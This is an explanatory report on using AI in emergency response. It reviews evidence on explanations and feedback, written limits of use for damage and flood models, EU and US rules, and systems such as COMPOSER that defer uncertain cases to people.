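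Users who never learn which answers were right cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that this lack of feedback explained much of the disappointing record. Their reanalysis, first released in December 2025, found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the results of Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment consisted of one session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

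The analysis used the same measure as Vaccaro and colleagues, which compares people and AI together with whichever does better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). In experiments without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

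A difference of about 0.6 is large for this field, and the mechanism is plausible. Someone who sees that the AI is usually wrong when its explanation relies on the patient's age can learn to distrust that explanation. In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned over time to follow a better-performing AI if they had useful signals to learn from.

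But the evidence is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have had other advantages. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the factors that Vaccaro's team had recorded, but they could not rule out unrecorded ones. The data do not fully support their conclusion that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback.

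Feedback does not always make explanations helpful. In an experiment on persuasive explanations, Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve accuracy. Participants may not have had enough practice. Each made 20 decisions after six practice cases, and because the AI was right about 70% of the time, they would have seen only about six AI errors in the main task. That gave them few chances to learn to recognize a misleading explanation. A better test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and follow them over hundreds of cases.

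Feedback is often poor in emergency work. A call taker may pass on a call and never hear what happened to the patient. The feedback that does arrive can be one-sided. A crew sent out for nothing will notice the mistake, but if a seriously ill caller was told to see a doctor in the morning, the call taker may never learn of the error. Flood forecasters find out within days whether the river rose, but severe floods are rare, so they see few of the outcomes that matter most. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

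### From untimed tasks to emergencies

Most of this research used tasks that are far from an emergency. The tasks in the articles pooled by Schemmer and colleagues include judging book reviews, recognising dog breeds and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants generally had no patients to treat and at most a few dollars at stake. The finding that explanations can increase agreement with wrong answers is the most likely to apply in emergencies, since it appears in several different tasks. The size of the effect could be quite different in a control room.

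Long explanations slow decisions, which is a problem when time is short. In the student drop-out experiment, people took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written explanation as without one. Marusich and colleagues found that responses were slowest with extremely persuasive explanations. They started timing only once the whole text had appeared on the screen, so the real delay was longer than the one they measured. As with uncertainty displays, a flood planner usually has time for the delay and a call taker often does not, and an average gain in accuracy close to zero hardly justifies it.

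Pressure could also make people read less. Many participants in the drop-out experiment spent only a few seconds on the AI's advice even with no time limit, and busy dispatchers would probably spend no more. Reading less might protect them from a misleading argument, but they might still assume the system has reasons, which could be enough to increase trust, as the random heat maps suggest. Researchers would have to test explanations under realistic time limits to find out.

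Accuracy is also a poor measure when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls are cardiac arrests and the AI misses two. A call taker who catches both improves overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which most experiments would be too small to detect. A pooled effect of 0.09, measured largely on other kinds of task, doesn't show whether explanations help people catch those two calls.

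The risk is greatest when the AI meets conditions it was not trained for. Suppose the system in the first example moves to a new region and is right on only 40 of 100 cases. Users who agree with it 80% of the time get 44 right and catch 12 of its 60 errors. If explanations raise agreement to 90%, users get 42 right and catch only 6 errors. More agreement now lowers accuracy, because the AI is wrong more often than it is right. Explanations that seemed helpful, or at least harmless, in the original region now lead users to accept more of the system's mistakes. Users may not notice the change, because the software's written reasons and heat maps can look as convincing as before.

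An agency that wants explanations in a live system should test them on its own staff, using past cases with and without the explanation and a realistic time limit. The cases must include enough AI errors to measure how often staff accept them, and should include some from unfamiliar conditions. The agency should report how often staff accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject correct advice.

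Explanations may be more useful in training than on the live screen. Staff could work through past calls or storms, see the AI's answer and its explanation, commit to a decision and then learn the outcome. This would give them the feedback that daily work lacks, and it would take no time during an emergency. The US forecasters also wanted to learn during training why guidance fails. Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the near-zero average is not evidence against this use. It still needs its own trial, in which staff train with explanations and then handle new cases without them.

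## Written limits on where and when a system should be used

Uncertainty indicators and explanations accompany an output, so users see them only once the system is running. A written limit can settle beforehand whether to run the system on a particular disaster at all. Suppose a county owns a damage model trained on hurricanes, and an earthquake strikes. If the developer has written "hurricanes only", the duty officer can put the model aside in seconds and send out engineers. Without that limit, the officer may run the model, which will still colour every building on the map. The officer may not discover that it doesn't work until crews find people trapped in buildings marked "no damage".

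### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars set such limits by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend the driving system to work, such as motorways in dry weather. This system is outside its ODD on a city street in the rain, and the human driver is responsible there. As Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues explain in *Meaningful human control* (2021), an ODD typically covers physical conditions, such as road structure and obstacles, and how the car interacts with its driver and with pedestrians.

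An emergency system needs both kinds of condition. For software that sorts emergency calls, the developer might list the languages and line quality used in testing and require a call taker to listen to every call. The developer of a flood model might restrict its use to a named river basin, and to times when the gauges are working and rainfall is no heavier than the heaviest in the training data.

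The system is inside its domain only if every condition holds. If each of six conditions holds in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all six hold in only 0.9⁶ = 53%. Each extra condition makes the system safer to rely on but allows its use in fewer emergencies, so a developer selling the system has a reason to keep the list short. A condition is also useful only if someone can check it at the time. An officer can read an image's pixel size from the file, but cannot check a condition such as "damage similar to the training data".

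Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a system's limits should cover what it ought and ought not to do, as well as technical conditions. They call this a "moral operational design domain". Their example is a hammer, which can drive a nail or injure a person, although only the first use is acceptable. Similarly, a damage model might predict quite accurately which houses would cost more to repair than to replace, but that would not mean a county may order demolitions based on an aerial image.

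The team suggests that designers identify these limits through interviews and workshops, and build them into the system where they can, much as a geofence keeps a drone out of forbidden airspace. Because moral reasons are hard to quantify and people disagree about them, the team expects the edges of the moral domain to stay blurred, and wants people to be free to decide that AI is unacceptable in a given context. The paper discusses automated cars and hiring, not emergencies, and does not test the idea. Its main practical use for an emergency agency is probably to list technical limits separately from moral ones, since new training data could remove the restriction to hurricanes but not a ban on demolishing a house that no inspector has visited.

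### Documents that carry the limits

Developers can already record a system's limits in several kinds of document. The best known is the model card, a short document published with a model, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It has separate fields for intended and out-of-scope uses, and it reports performance by group and condition. A card for a damage model could show that accuracy is good for timber houses and poor for concrete ones.

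Many developers leave out the limitations section of a model card, the most relevant part here. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those least often filled in. Even a complete card mainly helps whoever buys or installs the model, because a duty officer is unlikely to open it.

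Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed the Model Facts label to give clinicians the same information on a single page, and filled in an example for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its warnings is that the developers neither trained nor evaluated the model on patients in intensive care, so clinicians should not use it there without further evaluation. This is a good template for warnings on emergency systems, because a nurse knows without any calculation whether a patient is in intensive care. However, the paper does not measure whether the label changes clinicians' decisions.

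Medical devices come with instructions for use, which state the device's intended purpose and which patients it is unsuitable for. The manufacturer is legally responsible for these instructions, so they carry more weight than a model card. But they can run to dozens of pages, which is too long to read while treating a patient in an emergency.

Weather services attach notices to experimental forecasts, usually warning that the product is unofficial and may arrive late or not at all. These notices don't describe the product's limits. A forecaster looking at an experimental tornado probability needs to know in which storms it tends to fail, but the notice is the same for every storm.

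### SAPEA's four situations

SAPEA names four situations in which crisis managers should look for alternatives to AI. It chose to offer general principles rather than judge particular tools, so an officer can't apply them directly. The table shows why each one is hard to apply and suggests a narrower rule that an agency could write.

| Situation | Why an officer can't apply it as it stands | A rule an officer could apply |
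|---|---|---|
| Moral decisions that involve trade-offs | Almost every allocation of crews is a trade-off | A named supervisor decides whenever two urgent calls compete for one ambulance |
| Decisions that depend on local knowledge | The officer may not know what the model is missing | Outside the districts on the tested list, phone the local engineer before acting on the map |
| Unprecedented crises with no training data | Every disaster is new in some respect | Set the flood model aside if forecast rain exceeds the highest value in its training records |
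| Situations that call for human connection and empathy | This could mean a frightened caller or a negotiation between governments | Transfer any caller who asks for a person, and never use a chatbot to notify relatives of a death |

Taken literally, the advice on moral decisions would rule out AI in triage, because the purpose of triage is to decide who waits. SAPEA avoids this by separating analysis, where it thinks AI can help, from the decision. But the two are hard to separate in an emergency department, where a patient's category largely determines the order of treatment. A usable rule therefore has to specify which step a person takes. The wording "a human makes the final decision" is not specific enough if the human only confirms a category on a screen.

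Data can do most to clarify "unprecedented" situations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), whose work SAPEA cites, retrained an AI weather model after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 to 5 from its data. The model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill with category 5 storms there, evidently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This model therefore forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place better than a storm stronger than any in its data. In weather forecasting, a limit on intensity may matter more than a limit on geography. The reverse could easily be true for damage to buildings, which differ a great deal between countries.

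### What went wrong with damage assessment from drones

The best-documented case for written limits comes from a Texas A&M University group that grades building damage from drone images. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe is the first such system used in a real response. They trained eight models on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others, which included hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak.

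They scored the models with macro F1. For each damage class, P is the share of buildings with that label that deserve it, and R is the share of buildings in the class that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best model scored 0.554, where 1 is perfect and random labels would score 0.175. The model had clearly learned something that carried over to new disasters, but its map is no substitute for a finished survey. The score also averages over fire, wind and water, so an officer dealing with a wildfire would want the figure for wildfires.

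The state of Florida used this model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and a person inspected all the output before it went to emergency managers. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong. At Dekle Beach, a field crew with a poor internet connection shrank its image before sending it, so each pixel covered 25.3 cm of ground, compared with roughly 2 to 5 cm for the drone images in the group's dataset. The model still produced labels, but the researchers judged them invalid and withheld them.

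The full-resolution image arrived after the crews had gone home. When the researchers reran the model on it, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. The building outlines, which came from an existing map, also did not line up with the image, and correcting them changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected, so the sample was probably that small. Nobody compared the labels with inspections on the ground, so the percentages measure how often labels changed but not how often they were wrong. Still, the model is no use on reduced-resolution images if lowering the resolution changes the labels of about four buildings in five.

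A limit such as "hurricanes in Florida" would not have caught the problem at Dekle Beach. The state, type of storm and drone were all suitable, but the problem arose while the file was on its way to the researchers. A limit on image quality has to apply to the file that reaches the model, regardless of the camera's capabilities.

Successful tools also attract new users with new problems. Pennsylvania's emergency agency asked the team to run the same model on images of river flooding after Debby, taken from a crewed aircraft at 9 to 11 cm per pixel. In one example from that flood, misaligned outlines changed six of seven labels.

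Another limit lies in the training labels. People make these labels by looking at images, and they may label the same building differently depending on the image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. At least 29% of the buildings had different labels. The figure was 32% when each drone image was matched with the satellite image closest in time. People using satellite images reported less damage, especially minor and major damage, but about the same number of destroyed buildings.

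Some of the gap could be ordinary inconsistency between annotators. Labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed in only 7.4% of pairs, which suggests that inconsistency explains little of it. But reviewers had looked at all the satellite images of a building side by side, which must have pushed those labels towards agreement, so 7.4% is probably too low an estimate of the inconsistency. In addition, a single storm, Hurricane Ian, accounted for about 90% of the buildings.

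Even so, the result limits what any accuracy figure for a damage model can mean. A model that reproduced every satellite label would still disagree with drone labels on more than a quarter of buildings, and the study cannot show which labels were right because it had none from inspectors on the ground. An agency could use satellite maps with some confidence to find destroyed neighbourhoods, but should be wary of using them to decide which standing houses are safe or which owners qualify for repair money.

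Manzini and colleagues describe a harmful mistake of this kind that did not involve AI. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, officials used drone images instead of visiting buildings, and some of the people labelling the images made errors. Owners lost repairable houses. The agencies involved then gave up virtual inspections for future disasters, so the misuse also deprived them of a tool that might have worked well for other purposes.

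Users may not ask about these limits. When the Texas group trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, only one question was about the model's evaluation. The practitioners were mostly interested in whether the output would fit into their existing workflows. That is a reasonable concern for people with a disaster to manage, but it means developers have to volunteer the limits.

### A sample statement

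The statement below is for an invented damage model, with a pixel range based on the drone images in the Texas studies.

| Item | When not to use the Gulf Coast damage model |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Use it only to choose which houses inspectors visit first. Never use it to order a demolition, refuse aid or call off a search. |
| Hazard | Hurricane wind and storm surge. Do not use it after earthquakes, fires or tornadoes (untested), or where water entered houses with intact roofs (tested, and it missed most of the damage). |
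| Region | Coastal counties from Texas to Florida. Elsewhere: untested. |
| Buildings | Detached timber houses of one or two storeys. Do not use it for mobile homes, apartment blocks or concrete buildings. |
| Images | Drone images with pixels of 2 to 5 cm in the file that reaches the model. Do not use satellite images or reduced copies. Stop if building outlines visibly miss the roofs. |
| Local check | Before anyone acts on the map, inspectors visit 40 randomly chosen houses marked "no damage". If three or more have major damage, withdraw the map. |
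| Fallback | Send inspectors street by street, starting at the shore, with the standard paper form. Call the duty engineer on the number below. |

A vague disclaimer for the same model might read, "AI-generated results may contain errors. Please verify important information." Because it applies equally to every case, it gives an officer no reason to treat the Dekle Beach image differently from a sharp one. The sample statement would have ruled out that map as soon as someone checked the pixel size. It also specifies what to verify, how many houses to visit and what to do if the check fails.

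The local check is there because no list of conditions can cover everything that might differ in a new disaster. If m is the share of "no damage" houses that really have major damage, the chance that inspectors find at least three among 40 is

1 − Σ_{k=0}^{2} C(40, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k houses from 40. With a miss rate of 2%, the agency would withdraw the map needlessly about 5% of the time. With a miss rate of 15%, it would withdraw the map about 95% of the time. In between, the check is weak. A map that misses major damage in 5% of these houses would pass about two times in three, which is a good reason never to use it to call off a search. Two teams that need 15 minutes per house could finish in five hours, so the check suits a plan for the next day's inspections but not the first hours of a rescue.

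The statement separates conditions in which the model is untested from conditions in which tests have shown that it fails. The difference matters when the fallback is poor. If an earthquake has cut every road and no engineer can reach the town for two days, a commander might reasonably use an untested map, provided everyone knows it is untested. The same reasoning does not justify using a map that tests have shown to miss most of the damage. If a statement forbids both in the same words, people will eventually learn to ignore it.

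The limits also have to accompany the map's results whenever they are shared. After Debby, emergency managers told the Texas team that few people on site could open specialised map files, so the team started to send spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. If the limits appear only in the mapping software, people who receive the exported results won't see them. Adding a line about the limits at the top of every spreadsheet and in the margin of every image would take almost no effort.

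### Whether written limits change what people do

The closest test of such statements is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Its 225 participants, recruited online, each judged 30 cases in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images by type of scene, or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answer, and others saw the answer plus a note whenever the case belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one problem group and one of five in the other.

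In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. But in none of the three tasks were they significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the notes. In the satellite image task, the closest to damage mapping, neither the AI nor the notes made a significant overall difference, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time.

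The notes did help significantly with one group of birds. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart fairly well on their own. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes eliminated this drop in performance. A specific warning can therefore stop people from copying a known mistake, at least when they can recognise the right answer themselves.

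In the review task, the notes made no significant difference to people's accuracy on reviews with many exclamation marks. The AI was right on only one in five of these, and there were only two possible answers, so people could have been right on four in five by reversing its answer. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. This is a strong reason to name a fallback in every statement. For example, a statement that the model is unreliable for concrete buildings should also tell officers to send an engineer to them.

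The notes also did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, so an agency can't find out whether its warnings work by asking staff about trust. People tended to rely more on the AI for cases without a note. That was sensible in the experiment because the notes covered all the main weaknesses. In a new disaster, a warning may be missing because nobody has discovered the weakness yet, and an officer could mistake its absence for a sign of safety.

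Each note appeared beside the case it concerned, at the moment of decision. People readily ignore warnings in a manual or on a start-up screen. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Almost all agreed to the terms, and 98% failed to notice the clause.

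People often ignore frequent warnings, even when they appear at the right moment. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the drug safety alerts that hospital software shows to doctors as they prescribe, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the overrides were justified because the alert did not apply to the patient. People who see many irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss alerts without reading them. This is a reason to limit a when-not-to-use statement to the few conditions that matter most.

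A general disclaimer can also make people more cautious without making them more accurate. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and number estimates, and tested a disclaimer and other measures to discourage overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. The measures reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires following the system when it is right. Someone who trusts every answer less will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

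Disclaimers have become less common in chatbots' answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asked three times each, and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. On the 100 questions about acute emergencies, the 2022 model included a disclaimer in 13.7% of its answers, and the four models from 2025 included none.

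The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer systems have since replaced even the 2025 models. The researchers also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. This suits their purpose, but it makes the count a poor measure of safety in an emergency. For someone with chest pain, "call an ambulance now" is far more useful than "I am not a doctor", yet an answer with only the first would count as having no disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues call for disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Their study did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do, and the other evidence gives little reason to expect a standard disclaimer to have much effect.

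None of these experiments involved emergency staff or an emergency task. Apparently, no published trial has given dispatchers, triage nurses or damage assessors a statement of when not to use a system and measured whether they then set it aside. A fairly inexpensive exercise could test this by including some scenarios inside the limits and some outside.

### The EU AI Act

European law will soon require written limits for some emergency systems. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of the annex (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages patients in emergency healthcare. The European Emergency Number Association notes in *How the AI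 Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act subjects these systems to specific rules but does not ban them.

The list does not name flood forecasts or damage maps. SAPEA interprets point 5(d) as excluding early-warning and situational-awareness tools unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services. On that reading, a damage map that helps a county estimate repair costs would not be covered, but the same map could be if the developer offers it for deciding where fire crews go first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on this point. SAPEA also notes that the Act exempts systems used for military or national security purposes, which could include the response to a terrorist attack.

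The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising. A developer can therefore add "not for dispatch" to protect the public, or to keep its product out of the high-risk class while knowing that customers will use it for dispatch. The Act partly addresses this in Article 25, under which an agency that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A fire service that uses a repair-cost map to direct its crews might then be responsible for testing and documenting another organization's model.

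Article 13 requires every high-risk system to come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data the system needs and its performance for particular groups of people. For a call-sorting system, this could mean a separate figure for callers who speak a second language. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must take measures to follow the instructions. Together, the two articles would make much of a good when-not-to-use statement a legal requirement. However, they do not explicitly require a local check or a fallback, and the term "foreseeable circumstances" is loose enough for a developer to be vague.

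Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with measures that match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". Only one paragraph requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and it concerns the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. SAPEA goes further than this wording when it writes that the article explicitly prohibits high-risk systems that operate without routine human oversight, and that this rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is short.

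On this wording, software that sends an ambulance automatically seems lawful if a supervisor watches and can call the ambulance back, but it would be unlawful if nobody monitors the software or can stop it. SAPEA is therefore right about systems with no effective oversight, but the article contains no general rule that a person must approve each decision. EU data protection law comes closer to such a rule by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A refusal to send an ambulance would surely count as significant.

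Human oversight may not work under pressure. A supervisor may have the power to stop any of the 30 automatic dispatches on the screen but no time to notice which one is wrong. SAPEA found that developers of crisis tools do not consistently provide for human involvement or test it under stress. It also found no evidence on which level of control suits which crisis task.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These are the systems listed in Annex III, including those for emergency calls and dispatch. The National Law Review gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such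 as medical devices. Some triage software may count as a medical device, so its developers will need to work out which date applies. Until the duties apply, an agency that wants tested limits in writing has to ask for them in its contract.

### US federal rules

The United States has no comparable federal statute. The closest equivalent for emergency services is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it serves safety-critical functions of infrastructure, including emergency services. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems, including tests before deployment, continuing monitoring, operator training and human oversight. The memorandum binds federal agencies, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but not the local centres that answer most 911 calls.

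A more specific rule applies to emergency departments. Since January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services has required developers of certified health-record software to give users facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. The facts must include the tasks, situations or populations for which users should not apply the tool. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

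## Systems that detect their limits and hand the case to a person

A written limit only helps if the duty officer has read it, but software can enforce some limits itself by checking each incoming case and giving no answer when it has no good basis for one. Researchers call this abstention, or deferral when the case then goes to a person. Whether it helps depends on how well the software identifies the cases it would get wrong and how well people handle those cases.

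### Checking the input

The simplest check applies fixed rules before the model runs. A damage model can read the pixel size from the image file and reject anything coarser than 5 cm, which would have stopped the shrunken image from Dekle Beach. A flood model can reject a river level reading that has not changed for six hours during heavy rain. When a rule rejects an input, the officer learns exactly what is wrong and can often fix it, for example by asking the field crew for the original file.

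Rules catch only the faults that someone thought of, and most of them check one value at a time. A low heart rate and a high fever are each fairly common in an emergency department, but the two together are unusual. To catch unusual combinations, the software has to compare the whole case with the training data.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

One approach measures the distance between a new case x and the average training case μ. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the way inputs vary together, which the matrix Σ describes:

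D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose heart rate and temperature have a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both gets a D² of 5. If the temperature is two standard deviations above average but the heart rate is two below, D² is 20, although each value alone is no more extreme than before.

Measuring a case's distance from the training average works badly when the training data form separate groups. A ten-year-old may be close to the average of a training set of infants and adults, even though the set contains no similar cases. A density score avoids this by estimating how common similar cases were in training, but it can fail badly on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models scored photographs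 of house numbers as more typical than the training images. A damage-mapping system with such a check might accept a blurred, featureless image as ordinary.

A developer can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. If five networks each give a building a 60% probability of being destroyed, they agree that the case is ambiguous. If three give 100% and two give 0%, the average is also 60%, but the networks contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. The usual measure subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their average:

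disagreement = H(mean of p_m) − mean of H(p_m), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

This gives 0 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. But all the networks can be wrong together, as can the members of a weather ensemble.

All these scores need a cut-off. Developers usually set it so that the check flags a small share of familiar cases, say 5%. That limits needless flags but doesn't determine how many unfamiliar cases the check will catch. Developers can test that only with the unfamiliar cases they have, and the next disaster may be unfamiliar in a different way.

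### Coverage and selective risk

A familiar case can still be doubtful, such as a call in which the caller describes symptoms that fit both a panic attack and a heart attack. Many systems therefore also abstain when the model's confidence is low. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes this as rejecting a prediction at a specified cost. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the system should abstain when

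1 − (confidence in the top answer) > c

If handing a call over to a call taker is a fifth as harmful as an error, the system should hand over calls when its confidence is below 80%. This threshold assumes the system's confidence is well calibrated, so an overconfident model will hand over too few calls.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 emergency calls and gets 100 wrong. With a confidence threshold, it defers 200 calls to a person, including 60 of those it would have gotten wrong. Coverage is then 800 / 1,000 = 80%, and selective risk is 40 / 800 = 5%, half the original error rate of 10%.

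But callers also depend on what happens to the other 200 calls. If people err on a share h of them, the total number of errors is

40 + 200 × h

At h = 15%, the total falls from 100 to 70. At h = 40%, it rises to 120, so the agency has added work and made the service worse. Deferral breaks even when 40 + 200h = 100, which gives h = 60 / 200 = 30%, the AI's own error rate on the deferred calls. Deferral helps if people make fewer errors than the AI on those calls, whatever their error rate on ordinary calls.

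The best threshold also depends on the people who handle the deferred cases. The table extends the example with invented figures for what happens with fewer deferrals and with more.

| Calls deferred | AI errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Total errors if people err on 15% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 90% | 6.7% | 75 | 90 | 100 |
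| 200 | 60 | 80% | 5% | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| 400 | 80 | 60% | 3.3% | 80 | 140 | 180 |

Selective risk falls with each row down the table, but total errors eventually rise in every column. A vendor that advertises only selective risk can therefore make its product look better by deferring more calls. A system that breaks even at 200 deferrals can still reduce errors by deferring fewer calls. If people err on 30% of deferred calls, for example, deferring only the 100 most doubtful ones prevents ten errors.

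These totals treat all errors alike, so deferral could lower them and still cost lives if it replaced unnecessary ambulances with missed cardiac arrests.

### Learning when the person is likely to be right

A confidence threshold takes no account of who receives the case. Learned deferral estimates the person's chance of error as well, and defers when

P(AI wrong | case) > P(person wrong | case)

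Suppose the AI is 75% confident about each of two calls, one in the call taker's own language and one through an interpreter. Call takers have been right on 90% of similar calls in their own language but on only 60% of those through an interpreter. A confidence threshold of 80% would send both calls to a call taker. Learned deferral would send only the first and let the AI sort the second.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain confidence threshold with two learned methods. One trains a separate model of human error and compares its output with the AI's confidence. The other trains the AI together with the rule for handing cases to a person. Both learned methods need a record of what people decided on many past cases and which decisions were right. Dispatch centres rarely have such a record, and one from last year may not describe the current staff.

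*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also points out that learned deferral gives the AI full authority over the cases it keeps, which the person never sees. Most displays and explanations in emergency systems are designed for a person who makes every decision with the AI's advice. An agency that adopts deferral to save staff time needs to decide whether to give the AI that authority.

All three methods that Pesenti and colleagues tested deferred rare conditions at a disproportionately high rate. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed the rarer class, which appears to be a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. This pattern is sensible because a model is usually less reliable on conditions that are rare in its training data, but the methods still left more than half of the rare cases to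 the AI.

### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, which warns of sepsis, is one of the few systems that reject unfamiliar cases and have reached working emergency departments. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Every hour, COMPOSER takes in a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, and gives less weight to older measurements. A network compresses these into a short list of numbers, which the software compares with two stored sets of examples, one from past patients with sepsis and one from past patients without it.

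For each set, it calculates how unlike the others the new patient is, and finds the share of stored examples that are at least as unlike the rest:

p = (number of stored examples at least as unusual as the patient) / (number of stored examples)

COMPOSER adapts the ranking idea behind conformal prediction. It compares each patient with a set of septic examples and a set of non-septic examples. For each set, it calculates p, the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the patient. If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and most of a patient's blood results are missing. If only 20 septic and 30 non-septic examples are at least as unusual, p is 0.02 for the septic set and 0.03 for the non-septic set, so the patient is indeterminate. If 80 non-septic examples were at least as unusual,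 p would be 0.08 for that set, and COMPOSER would give a score.

When building the stored sets, Shashikumar and colleagues excluded examples that had too much missing data or that the model got badly wrong. COMPOSER therefore checks whether a patient resembles cases the model handles well, which is more useful than checking whether the patient resembles the training data in general.

The team developed and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from two US hospital systems. In emergency departments, it labelled 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis as indeterminate, and 7% to 10% of the hours with it. An indeterminate patient often gets a score an hour or two later, when more results arrive. Across the six groups of patients, a median of only 1.1% of septic patients were indeterminate for the whole period in which a warning would have counted. A system that sorts emergency calls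 cannot wait hours for more information before scoring a case.

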